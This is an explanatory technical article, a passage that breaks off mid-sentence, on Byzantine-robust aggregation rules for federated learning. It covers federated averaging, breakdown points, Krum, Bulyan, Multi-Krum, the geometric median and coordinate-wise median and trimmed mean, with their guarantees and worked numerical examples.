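# Byzantine-robust aggregation in federated averaging: what it guarantees against deviant participants

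## Federated averaging and the influence of a single participant

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leave their owners. Many participants, such as phones, hospitals or companies, each train a copy of the model on their own data and send only the result to a central server, which merges the results into the next version of the shared model. The standard method, federated averaging, merges them by taking an average. Averaging takes little computation and works well when every participant behaves as it should, but it doesn't limit how far one participant can shift the result. Byzantine-robust aggregation methods replace the average with a rule that limits how far a minority of faulty or hostile participants can shift it. Research on these methods is relevant to whether one copy that differs greatly from the rest can dominate a merged model.

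### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method at Google with phones in mind. To the server a model is just a list of d numbers, its parameters; the networks in their experiments had between about 200,000 and 5 million of them. Training proceeds in rounds, and one round goes like this:

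1. The server draws n participants at random and sends each of them the current parameters, $w$.
2. Each participant starts from $w$ and trains on its own data for several steps of gradient descent (small changes to the parameters, each in a direction that lowers the model's error on a batch of examples). Participant $i$ ends up with parameters $w_i$.
3. Participant $i$ sends back its update, $v_i = w_i - w$. Sending $w_i$ itself comes to the same thing, since the server already has $w$.
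4. The server takes a weighted average of the updates and adds it to $w$.

The weights follow the amount of data. If participant $i$ trained on $m_i$ examples, the new parameters are

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i v_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{m_i}{m_1 + \dots + m_n}.$$

A participant with 600 examples therefore counts twice as much as one with 300. When all participants have the same amount of data, every $p_i$ is 1/n and the formula is the ordinary mean.

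Taking several local steps in the second stage reduces communication, which on phones is a much tighter constraint than computation. McMahan and colleagues trained a next-word predictor on 10 million social-media posts, split by author among more than 500,000 simulated participants, with 200 taking part in each round. Federated averaging reached their target accuracy in 35 rounds, compared with 820 for a version in which each participant computed a single gradient per round.

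During local training, the copies of the model drift apart between one averaging and the next, and averaging works only while they stay in some sense comparable. In an experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 handwritten digits and then averaged their parameters. When the networks had started from different random parameters, the average was a bad model, although both networks were about equally good. When they had started from the same random parameters, the average had clearly lower error on the full training set than either network. This is why every round begins by sending everyone the same $w$. Copies with a common start can still drift too far apart. On a network that learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays, very long local training could make progress stall or reverse.

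### Byzantine participants

McMahan and colleagues treat participants that send corrupted updates as outside the scope of their work, and none of the four steps guards against them. The server never receives the data, so it cannot check an update by redoing the training. It also cannot check $m_i$ if it has only the participant's own report.

A Byzantine participant is one that may send anything. The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals camped around an enemy city must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. The paper's best-known result is that agreement by unsigned messages requires more than two-thirds of the generals to be loyal. This result does not carry over to federated averaging, because it depends on traitors telling different generals different things. In federated averaging, each participant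 sends one vector to one server, and Byzantine participants must make up less than half of the total.

Proofs usually assume that the Byzantine participants know a great deal. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lets them collude and gives them full knowledge of the aggregation rule (the function by which the server turns n updates into one) and of every update the others send. It assumes that only the server is reliable. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) also considers partial knowledge, where the attacker has the data and models only of the devices it controls, and describes full knowledge as mostly unrealistic because the data sit on so many separate machines. Assuming full knowledge does not weaken a proof, because a bound that holds against an attacker who knows everything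 also holds against one who knows little. It does limit what an experiment can show, since an attack that requires everybody's updates may never be practical.

The number of Byzantine participants, f, counts devices, so one person with enough fake accounts may account for a large f. Fang and colleagues note that an attacker can compromise existing devices or register fake ones.

"Byzantine" also covers several kinds of participant that an operator would want to tell apart. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists causes of failure that include software bugs, network delays, biased local datasets and attacks. A faulty participant sends bad updates unintentionally. A hostile participant chooses its update for the effect on the aggregate, and may make it look ordinary. An honest but strongly diverged participant follows the protocol, but its update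 is still far from the others, perhaps because its data are unusual or because it trained for longer.

The formal definition covers all of these, since "anything at all" includes an honest result from odd data. A guarantee against f Byzantine participants therefore also holds against f diverged copies, though it is probably pessimistic for them, because a diverged copy does not choose its update to exploit the rule. The operator wants to keep garbage out of the average, but a diverged copy may hold the only data on some rare case, and a rule that excludes its update loses that data. The server receives only the update vector, with no information about how it was produced. Differences between honest updates that come from different data are called heterogeneity, which causes problems of its own.

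### Why no weighted sum tolerates even one

Federated averaging is a linear rule: it multiplies each update by a fixed weight and adds up the results. One might hope to make it safe by choosing the weights more cleverly. Blanchard and colleagues showed that this cannot work. Take any rule of the form

$$F = \lambda_1 v_1 + \lambda_2 v_2 + \dots + \lambda_n v_n$$

in which no weight is zero, and let U be any vector whatever. A single Byzantine participant can make F equal to U.

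The proof takes two lines. Say the Byzantine participant is number n, and write S for what the others contribute together, $S = \lambda_1 v_1 + \dots + \lambda_{n-1} v_{n-1}$. If participant n sends

$$v_n = \frac{U - S}{\lambda_n},$$

then $F = S + \lambda_n v_n = S + (U - S) = U$.

This result applies to any vectors, including gradients and the parameter changes used in federated averaging. It also holds in every round, so the participant can choose what the shared model becomes after each one and can keep training from ever converging.

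Small weights do not protect the average from a deviant participant. In a round with 200 equal participants, each has a weight of 1/200, so a participant who wants to shift the average by some amount has to send a deviation 200 times as large. Such a deviation is conspicuous, but a linear rule cannot adjust its weights in response. Setting the offender's weight to zero would work, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, if the server could tell who the offender was. Fixing some weights at zero in advance only leaves the remaining participants in control of the average. A rule that gives suspicious vectors less weight is no longer linear, because its weights depend on the updates themselves. Every robust rule uses this kind of dependence, starting with Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in the same paper and which selects one update that lies close to many others.

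The proof requires the participant to know S, the combined contribution of everyone else. If the participant uses an estimate $\hat{S}$ instead, the aggregate is $U + (S - \hat{S})$, which misses the target $U$ by exactly the error of the estimate. Honest updates tend to be similar, so a participant can compute one from its own data to learn roughly what the others will send. A participant who only wants to wreck the model doesn't need an estimate, because any sufficiently large vector will do.

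For example, seven equally weighted participants might train a model with a single parameter. Five are honest and send updates of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.05 and 1.35, which sum to 5 and have a mean of 1.0. The other two are Byzantine, and both send 10. The mean of all seven updates is then 25/7, or about 3.57, more than two and a half times the largest honest update. The two Byzantine participants, fewer than a third of the group, contribute 20 of the 25 units in the sum.

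The two deviant participants could also have aimed for a particular value. To reverse the aggregate to −1, they must make the seven updates sum to −7. The honest updates sum to 5, so the two must add −12, or −6 each. If they did not know the honest updates and guessed that they averaged 1.05, they would overshoot slightly, and the aggregate would be about −1.04.

A copy that has diverged without any bad intent shifts the average just as a malicious one would. With equal weights, k of n participants that all lie a distance D from the mean of the rest, in the same direction, move the overall mean by kD/n. This shift grows in proportion to D without limit, so under plain averaging a single copy can dominate the result if it is far enough away.

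### The breakdown point

Statisticians studied this problem long before federated learning existed, using a measure called the breakdown point. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) traces the measure to Frank Hampel's 1968 dissertation and its version for finite lists of numbers to Donoho and Huber. For an estimate computed from n numbers, the breakdown point is the smallest share k/n for which replacing k of the numbers with arbitrary values can push the estimate beyond every bound. In federated learning, it is the smallest share f/n of Byzantine participants that can make the aggregate's error arbitrarily large.

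One replacement is enough to break down the mean, so its breakdown point is 1/n, or 1/7 for a list of seven. The median is the middle value of the sorted list. In the example, the sorted updates are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.05, 1.35, 10 and 10, so the median is the fourth, 1.05. It is still 1.05 if the two Byzantine participants send ten million instead of 10, and it falls to 0.9 if both send −10. They cannot move it outside that range. In general, while more than half of the numbers are honest, the median cannot exceed the largest honest number, because more than half of the list would then lie below the median. By the same reasoning, it cannot be less than the smallest honest number. If four of the seven participants are Byzantine and all send the same value, such as 10, that value becomes the median. The median of seven numbers therefore breaks down at 4/7, and the breakdown point approaches one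 half for long lists.

(Conventions differ by one step. The MIT lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) define the breakdown point as the largest share that does no such damage, which gives 0 for the mean and 3/7 for the median of seven.)

No aggregation rule can guarantee a bounded error once half of the participants are Byzantine, at least without outside information. A list that Davies and Gather use shows why. Three participants send 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3, and three others send the same numbers increased by some amount λ: 1.5 + λ, 1.8 + λ and 1.3 + λ. Either trio could be the honest one. Suppose a rule guaranteed that the aggregate would stay within a distance M of the honest mean. The rule receives the same six numbers whichever trio is honest, so it must return the same aggregate in both cases, and that aggregate must be within M of both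 trios' means. For any M, setting λ = 3M puts the two means 3M apart, so no number is within M of both.

The argument uses two properties of the rule. It treats participants alike, so it cannot favour one trio by name. It is also translation equivariant, which means that adding a constant to every update adds the same constant to the aggregate. The mean and the median have both properties. The ceiling no longer applies if a rule lacks one of them. A server that knew one participant to be honest could copy that participant's update. Davies and Gather observe that a rule with prior knowledge of the range containing the right answer can reach a breakdown point of 1 by never returning a value outside that range. This result is partly a matter of definition, because the output stays bounded however many participants are Byzantine, but a Byzantine majority may still decide where in the range it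 falls.

Davies and Gather add the caveat that if the upper trio is not an exact shifted copy of the lower one, say because one number is 1.51 + λ instead of 1.5 + λ, then some rule, however contrived, could distinguish the trios and avoid breaking down. This offers little protection against Byzantine participants who know the honest updates, because they can copy the spacing exactly.

Research on robust aggregation assumes that Byzantine participants are a minority. Fang and colleagues assume that the attacker controls fewer than half of the devices, and *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) treats f < n/2 as the optimal tolerance a rule can have.

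Staying below the breakdown point guarantees only that the error is bounded, and the bound may be large. Lamport and colleagues argued that if generals choose between attack and retreat by majority vote, a few traitors can change the outcome only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither decision could be called bad. Similarly, how far a minority can move the median depends on how much the honest participants disagree. In the example, the minority could only move it between 0.9 and 1.05, but the range would have been far wider if the honest updates had been scattered. It is much less clear whether any value within the range of the honest updates is also harmless for a model with millions of parameters trained over hundreds of rounds. An evaluation of each rule should therefore include how far a Byzantine minority can move the aggregate, both in a single round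 and over many.

The other is whether a small change in the parameters means a small change in the model's behaviour. Every bound in this field limits the distance between vectors, which is an imperfect guide to behaviour. The two digit-recognition networks with different starting points both performed well, but the average of their parameters performed badly. An attacker may exploit this by looking for an aggregate that is close to the honest one and behaves the same on ordinary inputs, but differently on a few that the attacker has chosen.

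## Proofs for rules that compare whole updates: Krum, Bulyan and the geometric median

With a single parameter, the server can sort the updates and take the middle one. Updates with millions of parameters have no such order, so "the middle" needs another definition. One approach is to treat each update as a point in d-dimensional space and judge it by its straight-line distance from the others:

$$\|u-v\| = \sqrt{(u_1-v_1)^2+\dots+(u_d-v_d)^2}.$$

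Krum, Bulyan and the geometric median all use this distance, which combines d separate differences into one number. This makes the rules simple to analyse but also causes their main weakness.

### Krum

The obvious distance-based rule outputs the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, in *Brief Announcement*, a short version of their work on Krum, explain why this rule tolerates only one Byzantine participant. If there are two, one can send a very remote vector, which moves the mean of all the updates away from the honest ones, and the other can send that displaced mean. The mean of a set of points always has the smallest sum of squared distances to them, so the rule selects the second Byzantine update. In the seven-participant example, a Byzantine update of 1,000 would make the mean of the first six updates 167.5. If the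 seventh participant sends 167.5, the mean stays the same and the rule outputs 167.5.

Blanchard and colleagues solved this by leaving remote updates out of the sum. They named their rule Krum, after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. The server does the following in each round:

1. For each update $v_i$, it finds the n − f − 2 other updates nearest to $v_i$.
2. It adds up the squared distances from $v_i$ to these neighbours. The sum is the score of $v_i$.
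3. It outputs the update with the lowest score.

The operator has to choose f in advance, because the number of neighbours depends on it. In the seven-participant example f is 2, so each update has three neighbours. If both Byzantine participants send 10, the scores are:

| Update | Three nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.05 | 0.2525 |
| 0.9 | 1.0, 1.05, 0.7 | 0.0725 |
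| 1.0 | 1.05, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.1025 |
| 1.05 | 1.0, 0.9, 1.35 | 0.1150 |
| 1.35 | 1.05, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.4150 |
| 10 (each) | 10, 1.35, 1.05 | 154.925 |

Krum outputs 0.9, which is 0.1 below the honest mean. The two Byzantine updates are at distance zero from each other, but each is scored on its distances to its three nearest neighbours, two of which must be honest. In general, a Byzantine update has at most f − 1 Byzantine neighbours, so when n is at least 2f + 3, at least two of its neighbours are honest, and it can get a low score only by being close to them.

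The proof for Krum bounds how far a winning Byzantine update can be from its honest neighbours. Each honest update has n − f − 2 neighbours, which leaves f + 1 other updates. At most f of those are Byzantine, so at least one is honest and at least as far away as every neighbour. Distances between honest updates therefore bound every honest score, whatever the Byzantine participants send. A winning Byzantine update scores no higher than any honest update, so the same bound limits how far it can be from its honest neighbours.

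Byzantine participants can still shift Krum's output. If the two in the example both send 1.3 instead of 10, each of their updates has a score of 0 + 0.0025 + 0.0625 = 0.065. This is lower than the 0.0725 of the update 0.9, so Krum outputs 1.3. They could not have moved the median above 1.05.

In each round, Krum outputs one participant's update unchanged and gives the other n − 1 updates no weight. The chosen update must have many close neighbours. An update that diverges strongly, even an honest one, has no influence as long as enough of the others lie close together.

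### The resilience guarantee and its noise condition

Blanchard and colleagues proved their guarantee for distributed gradient descent, in which each participant sends one gradient per round. They assume that the honest gradients are independent random draws from the same distribution and that their mean is the true gradient, $g$. An aggregation rule F is then $(\alpha, f)$-Byzantine resilient, for an angle $\alpha$ below 90 degrees, if two conditions hold whatever the f Byzantine participants send:

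$$\text{(i)}\quad \langle \mathbb{E}F,\, g\rangle \;\ge\; (1-\sin\alpha)\,\|g\|^2 \;>\; 0,$$

and (ii) for r = 2, 3 and 4, the average of $\|F\|^r$ stays below a fixed combination of the corresponding averages for honest gradients.

Condition (i) means the aggregate's expected value points in roughly the same direction as the true gradient, so a small enough step lowers the model's error on average. Condition (ii) rules out aggregates that are right on average but occasionally very large.

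Krum meets this definition if n is at least 2f + 3 and the honest gradients are precise enough. Write $\sigma$ for the noise in one parameter, so that the total noise, the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true one, is $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$. The requirement is

$$\eta\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \|g\|, \qquad \eta^2 = 2(n-f) + 2f\cdot\frac{(f+1)(n-f-1)-1}{n-2f-2}.$$

For n = 20 and f = 5, the fraction is 83/8 = 10.375, so $\eta^2$ is 30 + 10 × 10.375 = 133.75 and $\eta$ is about 11.6. The true gradient must be at least 11.6 times as long as the total noise in an honest participant's estimate. With 20 participants, $\eta$ is about 6.5 for f = 1 and 28.4 for f = 8, the largest f Krum can tolerate.

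Averaging a gradient over b examples divides its noise by $\sqrt{b}$, so participants can reduce the noise by using more examples, but the number needed can be large. If the noise from a single example is ten times the length of the gradient, each honest participant needs about 13,400 examples per gradient to satisfy the condition with n = 20 and f = 5.

The condition also becomes harder to satisfy as training approaches a good solution, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise from sampling examples generally does not. The formal convergence theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the noise shrinks along with the gradient. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* calls this assumption "vanishing variance" and lists it among those that often fail in practice. Blanchard and colleagues give their theorem a more modest reading, in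 which training reaches a region where the gradient's norm is at most $\eta\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ and Byzantine participants can exploit the noise to bias Krum's choice.

The factor of 11.6 is partly an artifact of the proof, which adds up error terms for all the honest participants even though Krum selects only one update. Even with f = 0, the formula gives $\sqrt{2n}$, or 6.3 for 20 participants. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a better proof could lower the factor. The proof also assumes that each honest update is an unbiased estimate of one common gradient. Federated averaging violates this assumption because participants take several local training steps on their own data, and this mismatch is harder to repair.

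### How one large error hides in a distance

Krum's proof limits the total error of the aggregate but not how that error is distributed over the parameters. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) showed how much this matters when the number of parameters, d, is large.

Take a model with d = 1,000,000 parameters and honest updates that scatter around a common mean, with independent noise of 0.01 in each parameter. Two honest updates differ by the noise of both, so their squared distance is about

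$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 2 \times 0.01^2 = 200.$$

Now suppose a Byzantine participant sends the honest mean itself, but with one parameter moved by 5, which is 500 times the normal noise. The mean has no noise of its own, so this update differs from an honest one by the noise of that one update, plus the planted error:

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01^2 + 5^2 = 100 + 25 = 125.$$

Each honest neighbour adds 125 to the score of the corrupted update and 200 to the score of an honest one, so Krum selects the corrupted update. It would do so even if the planted error were nearly 10, because the squared distance from an honest update to the mean is 100 less than to another honest update. In general, the largest error in a single parameter that Krum would still select is about $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, which grows with the size of the model even if the noise per parameter stays the same.

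This does not contradict Krum's theorem. The total noise in this example is 10, so with n = 20 and f = 5 the theorem applies only if the gradient is longer than 116. An error of 5 barely changes the direction of such a vector. Under a linear approximation, the aggregate still lowers the loss on average, but a change of 5 in one weight of a neural network may be far outside the range where that approximation holds. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore argue that convergence is too weak a goal. The loss of a neural network has many flat regions of very different quality, and a Byzantine participant can steer training into a bad one without violating the theorem. They also tested this in attack experiments.

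*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) considers a harsher setting, in which a different set of participants may have corrupted values for each parameter. It shows that no rule that outputs one of its inputs unchanged, as Krum does, is resilient there, because every update may contain a corrupted value.

### Bulyan

El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed Bulyan as a remedy. It uses distances to choose a set of plausible updates and then checks the values of each parameter separately:

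1. The server runs Krum on the updates, moves the winner to a selected set, and repeats this on the remaining updates until the set contains n − 2f of them.
2. For each parameter, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to that median.

The second step uses a variant of the trimmed mean, which discards extreme values for each parameter before averaging. The remaining values usually come from different participants for different parameters, so the output is generally not any single participant's update.

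A counting argument shows why the average excludes large errors. At most f of the n − 2f selected updates are Byzantine, so at least n − 3f are honest. For each parameter, the server averages only the n − 4f values closest to the median, so it leaves out at least f honest ones. The median lies within the range of the honest values because most of the selected updates are honest. A Byzantine value can therefore enter the average only if it is about as close to the median as honest values are.

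In the million-parameter example with seven participants, one of them Byzantine, the selected set has five updates. If the corrupted update is among them, one of the five values for the affected parameter is off by 5 and the other four differ by about 0.01. The server averages only the three values nearest the median, which excludes the corrupted one. In general, El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that Bulyan's expected error in any one parameter is on the order of the total noise divided by $\sqrt{d}$. Here that is 10/1,000 = 0.01, compared with an error of almost 10 that Krum could allow. Byzantine participants can still introduce deviations no larger than the ordinary noise, and they may do so every round.

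Bulyan requires n to be at least 4f + 3, so with 100 participants it tolerates 24 Byzantine ones, while Krum tolerates 48. Bulyan's guarantee does not cover the standard example of two Byzantine participants among seven, because tolerating two requires at least eleven participants.

Bulyan also wastes data, because when n is exactly 4f + 3 it averages only three values per parameter, however many participants there are. Its output is therefore noisier than the mean of all the honest updates, though honest participants can compensate with larger batches. Bulyan is also subject to Krum's noise condition, and *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives the same constant $\eta$ for both rules. With 23 participants, the minimum for f = 5, the gradient would have to be about 11.3 times as long as the total noise to meet this condition.

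### Multi-Krum

Multi-Krum is a simpler attempt to use more of the honest updates. The server computes Krum's scores once, selects the m updates with the lowest scores, and outputs their average:

$$F_m = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in S_m} v_i,$$

where $S_m$ is the selected set. Setting m = 1 gives Krum. In the seven-participant example with both Byzantine updates at 10, choosing m = n − f = 5 selects exactly the five honest updates and returns their mean, 1.0. If the Byzantine participants send 1.3 instead, both of their updates are selected, together with 0.9, 1.05 and 1.35. The average is 1.18, closer to the honest mean than Krum's 1.3. The honest updates 0.7 and 1.0 drop out.

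Averaging several updates, as Multi-Krum does, reduces the high-dimension weakness but does not remove it. Suppose five of 20 participants each send the honest mean with 5 added to the same parameter. They have the lowest scores, so Multi-Krum with m = 15 includes all five, and the aggregate moves by 25/15 in that parameter. That is about 1.7, or roughly 170 times the ordinary noise.

Blanchard and colleagues proved resilience only for a slower version, which runs Krum m times and removes the winner after each run, and only for large enough n. They left the one-pass version as an open problem. In *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026), Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues present what they describe as the first robustness proof for the one-pass version, though they count one more neighbour than the original Krum does. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* had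 already bounded a close variant in 2022.

Bareilles and colleagues measure robustness without assuming anything about how the honest updates are distributed. For a set S of n − f honest updates with mean $\bar v_S$, they define the robustness coefficient of a rule F as

$$\kappa^* = \sup \frac{\|F(v_1,\dots,v_n)-\bar v_S\|^2}{\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|v_i-\bar v_S\|^2}.$$

The numerator is the squared error of the aggregate, and the denominator is the average squared spread of the honest updates. The supremum (sup) is the largest value of this ratio over all possible updates and honest sets. A finite $\kappa^*$ guarantees a bounded error at any noise level, whereas the 2017 resilience definition guarantees a useful direction only at low noise.

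For n = 20 and f = 5, the bounds from Bareilles and colleagues place $\kappa^*$ between 1.5 and 8.7 for Krum and between 2 and 5.8 for Multi-Krum with m = 15. Taking square roots of the upper bounds, the distance from the output to the honest mean is at most 3.0 times the honest spread for Krum and 2.4 times for Multi-Krum. The two ranges for $\kappa^*$ overlap, so the proofs do not show which rule has the smaller worst-case error at these numbers. The upper bounds differ more when a smaller share of participants is Byzantine. For n = 100 and f = 10, they are 6.6 for Krum and 2.6 for Multi-Krum with m = 90. Bareilles and colleagues also cite several experimental comparisons in which Multi-Krum did better than Krum, and report that practitioners generally prefer it.

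The honest spread in this definition is again a total over all parameters. In the million-parameter example it is 10, so a coefficient of 5.8 allows an error of up to 24, all of which could fall on one parameter under this definition.

### The geometric median

The geometric median does not select updates at all. It is the point z with the smallest weighted sum of distances to the updates:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\,\|z-v_i\|,$$

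where $p_i$ is the weight of participant i, as in federated averaging. Squaring the distances in this formula would give the ordinary weighted mean. The difference is easiest to picture in terms of forces. Under the mean, each update pulls on z with a force proportional to its distance, so a remote update can outweigh all the others. Under the geometric median, each update pulls with a force equal to its weight, however far away it is. With one parameter and equal weights this is the ordinary median, which is 1.05 in the seven-participant example.

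A strongly diverged copy therefore keeps a limited influence on the result, whereas Krum gives it none. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, use a classical bound on this influence. If Byzantine participants hold a share $\theta$ of the total weight, with $\theta$ below one half, then for any point c

$$\|z^*-c\| \le \frac{2(1-\theta)}{1-2\theta}\,\max_{i\ \text{honest}}\|v_i-c\|.$$

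If Byzantine participants hold a quarter of the weight, the geometric median is at most three times as far from the honest mean as the farthest honest update is. The factor rises to 11 at 45 per cent and to 51 at 49 per cent. This bound is often pessimistic. In the example, where the Byzantine share $\theta$ is 2/7, it allows an error of 1.17, but the two Byzantine participants can move the median no farther than 0.1 from the honest mean.

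The bound is on the deviant participants' combined weight, not their number. If participants are weighted by how much data they report, a single participant that claims more than half of all the examples controls the result.

High dimension weakens the geometric median too. Suppose 15 honest participants in the million-parameter example face five Byzantine ones, who all send the honest mean with one parameter moved by 5. If z has moved by t in that parameter, each honest update pulls it back with a force of only $t/\sqrt{100+t^2}$. Most of each honest update's pull is along the other parameters, where the honest pulls cancel out. The five Byzantine updates pull the other way with a combined force of 5, so the forces balance when $15t/\sqrt{100+t^2} = 5$. This gives t ≈ 3.5, about 350 times the ordinary noise in that parameter.

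No general formula gives the geometric median directly, so Pillutla and colleagues approximate it by repeated averaging, using a smoothed version of an algorithm by Weiszfeld. Starting from some estimate z, each pass computes

$$\beta_i = \frac{p_i}{\max(\nu,\ \|z-v_i\|)}, \qquad z_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_i \beta_i v_i}{\sum_i \beta_i},$$

where $\nu$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An update ten times as far from z as another gets a tenth of its weight. In the seven-participant example with two updates at 10, the estimate starts at the mean, 3.57, and moves to 2.25, 1.57 and 1.30 in three passes, on its way to 1.05. Pillutla and colleagues found that three to five passes gave a good solution in their simulations.

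Pillutla and colleagues chose the Weiszfeld algorithm partly for privacy. Many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server the average of the updates but not the individual updates. Krum requires the distances between individual updates, and Pillutla and colleagues consider it unclear how to compute such rules securely. The Weiszfeld algorithm requires only weighted averages, so it can run on the existing protocol, with about three times as much communication as federated averaging.

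Each participant computes its own weight $\beta_i$, and nobody can check it. A participant that reports a false weight brings back the problem of plain averaging. Pillutla and colleagues therefore allow arbitrary updates in their guarantee but assume that everyone follows the protocol during aggregation. They note that full Byzantine robustness is provably impossible with secure averaging alone. A server avoids this problem if it receives the individual updates and computes the weights itself.

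When participants are sampled at random, a corrupted quarter of the population can make up half or more of the sample in an unlucky round. With ten participants per round, this would happen about 8 per cent of the time. Pillutla and colleagues include this risk in a convergence proof for least-squares regression with identically distributed data. Their proof requires about 700 participants per round to cover 3.3 million rounds with a quarter of the population corrupted and a 1 per cent chance of failure.

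Their simulations trained models on handwritten characters and Shakespeare's plays. When corrupted participants sent updates computed to reverse the average, federated averaging diverged in nearly every setting, but the geometric median still converged. When participants instead trained on corrupted data (inverted images or reversed text), the geometric median was more accurate for a linear model, and the two methods were about equally accurate for neural networks.

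### Computing costs

The rules differ considerably in how many participants they need and how much computation they require, as the table shows for equal weights and f = 5. The table includes minimum diameter averaging, which examines every subset of n − f updates, selects the one whose two most distant members are closest together, and averages the updates in it.

| Rule | Smallest n for f = 5 | Order of computation per round |
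|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | no guarantee | nd |
| Krum | 13 | n²d |
| Multi-Krum, one pass | 11 | n²d |
| Bulyan | 23 | n²d |
| Geometric median | 11 | nd per pass |
| Minimum diameter averaging | 11 | n²d, plus a search through all subsets |

With 100 participants and a million parameters, averaging adds 100 million numbers. Krum compares 4,950 pairs of updates, which requires about 5 billion squared differences. Multi-Krum and Bulyan can reuse the same distances, so their operation counts are of the same order of magnitude. Three passes of the geometric median take roughly 600 million operations. All of these are feasible because the number of operations grows only in proportion to the number of parameters, d.

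Minimum diameter averaging has to search through subsets of the updates, which is feasible only for small groups. With n = 20 and f = 5 there are 15,504 subsets, but with n = 100 and f = 20 there are about 5 × 10²⁰. However, the rule has a much tighter guarantee. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* bounds the largest possible error of several rules, in units of the largest distance between two honest updates. For n = 20 and f = 5, the bounds are 2.2 for a variant of Krum, 2.1 for the geometric median and 0.67 for minimum diameter averaging. No rule can have a bound below 0.33.

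## Proofs for rules that treat each parameter separately: median and trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean work on one parameter at a time from the start, without Bulyan's selection by distance (a "coordinate" is one entry of a vector). They need only 2f + 1 participants, while Bulyan needs 4f + 3. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how much accuracy the two rules lose in exchange for robustness.

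### The two rules

For the coordinate-wise median, the server collects the n values that participants sent for parameter k and outputs the middle one:

$$F_k = \text{median}(v_{1,k}, \dots, v_{n,k}).$$

It does this separately for each of the d parameters. For the trimmed mean, the operator first chooses a number t. The server then sorts the n values for each parameter, discards the t smallest and the t largest, and averages the rest:

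$$F_k = \frac{1}{n-2t}\sum_{i=t+1}^{n-t} v_{(i),k},$$

where $v_{(i),k}$ is the i-th smallest value.

In the seven-participant example with both Byzantine updates at 10, the median is 1.05. For the trimmed mean with t = 2, the server discards 0.7, 0.9 and both tens, and averages 1.0, 1.05 and 1.35, which gives 1.133. If both Byzantine participants send −10 instead, the trimmed mean is 0.867. These are the extremes, because raising one of the seven values never lowers the result. The Byzantine participants can therefore move the trimmed mean at most 0.133 from the honest mean, and the median at most 0.1.

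Increasing t moves the trimmed mean from the ordinary mean toward the median. With t = 0 it is the ordinary mean, and with seven participants and t = 3 it is the median. It is also the median with four participants and t = 1, because the median of an even number of values is the average of the middle two. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) gives this as the reason the two rules produced nearly identical results in its experiments with four participants.

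Both rules can return a combination of values that no participant sent. If three participants send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0). Each participant changed a different parameter, and the median drops all three changes, while the mean would keep a third of each. A diverged copy therefore has no effect on a parameter that it alone has changed. Where the other participants' values differ, the copy still counts as one value above or below the middle, so it has a limited influence on the result.

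### Why the result stays within the honest range

If t is at least f, the trimmed mean of each parameter lies between the smallest and largest honest values. Suppose a Byzantine value survives the trimming. The server has discarded t values that are at least as large. At most f − 1 of those are Byzantine, since the survivor is itself one of the f, so at least one is honest. Likewise, at least one of the t values discarded at the bottom is honest. Every surviving Byzantine value therefore lies between two honest ones, so the average of all surviving values is within the honest range.

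If t is smaller than f, the guarantee no longer holds. With t = 1 in the example, the server discards 0.7 and one of the 10s. The other 10 stays in the average, which is then 2.86. The Byzantine participants could make this average arbitrarily large by sending larger numbers.

The benefit over distance-based rules is clearest in the million-parameter example, with five of 20 participants adding 5 to the same parameter. If the honest noise follows a normal distribution, the aggregate moves in that parameter by roughly these amounts:

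| Rule | Shift in the attacked parameter |
|---|---|
| Krum | 5 |
| Geometric median | 3.5 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 15 | 1.7 |
| Trimmed mean, t = 5 | 0.005 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.004 |

The last two shifts are about half the ordinary noise of one honest participant, and sending 5,000 instead of 5 would not enlarge them. Both rules therefore keep each parameter close to its honest value. But the Byzantine participants can shift all million parameters at once. Together, these small shifts move the aggregate a distance of about 4 from the honest centre under the median and 5 under the trimmed mean, compared with 10 for a typical honest update.

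### How fast the error shrinks with more data

Yin and colleagues analysed a setting in which each of n participants holds s examples, all drawn from the same distribution. In every round, each honest participant computes a gradient over all its examples, and the server aggregates the gradients and takes one step. Because the examples stay the same from round to round, Byzantine participants who know them could steer training towards parameters where the honest gradients happen to be misleading. Yin and colleagues therefore bound the aggregate's error for all possible parameter values at once, so the bound holds whichever parameters training reaches.

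After enough rounds, the distance between the trained parameters and the best possible ones is, for the trimmed mean with t proportional to f, on the order of
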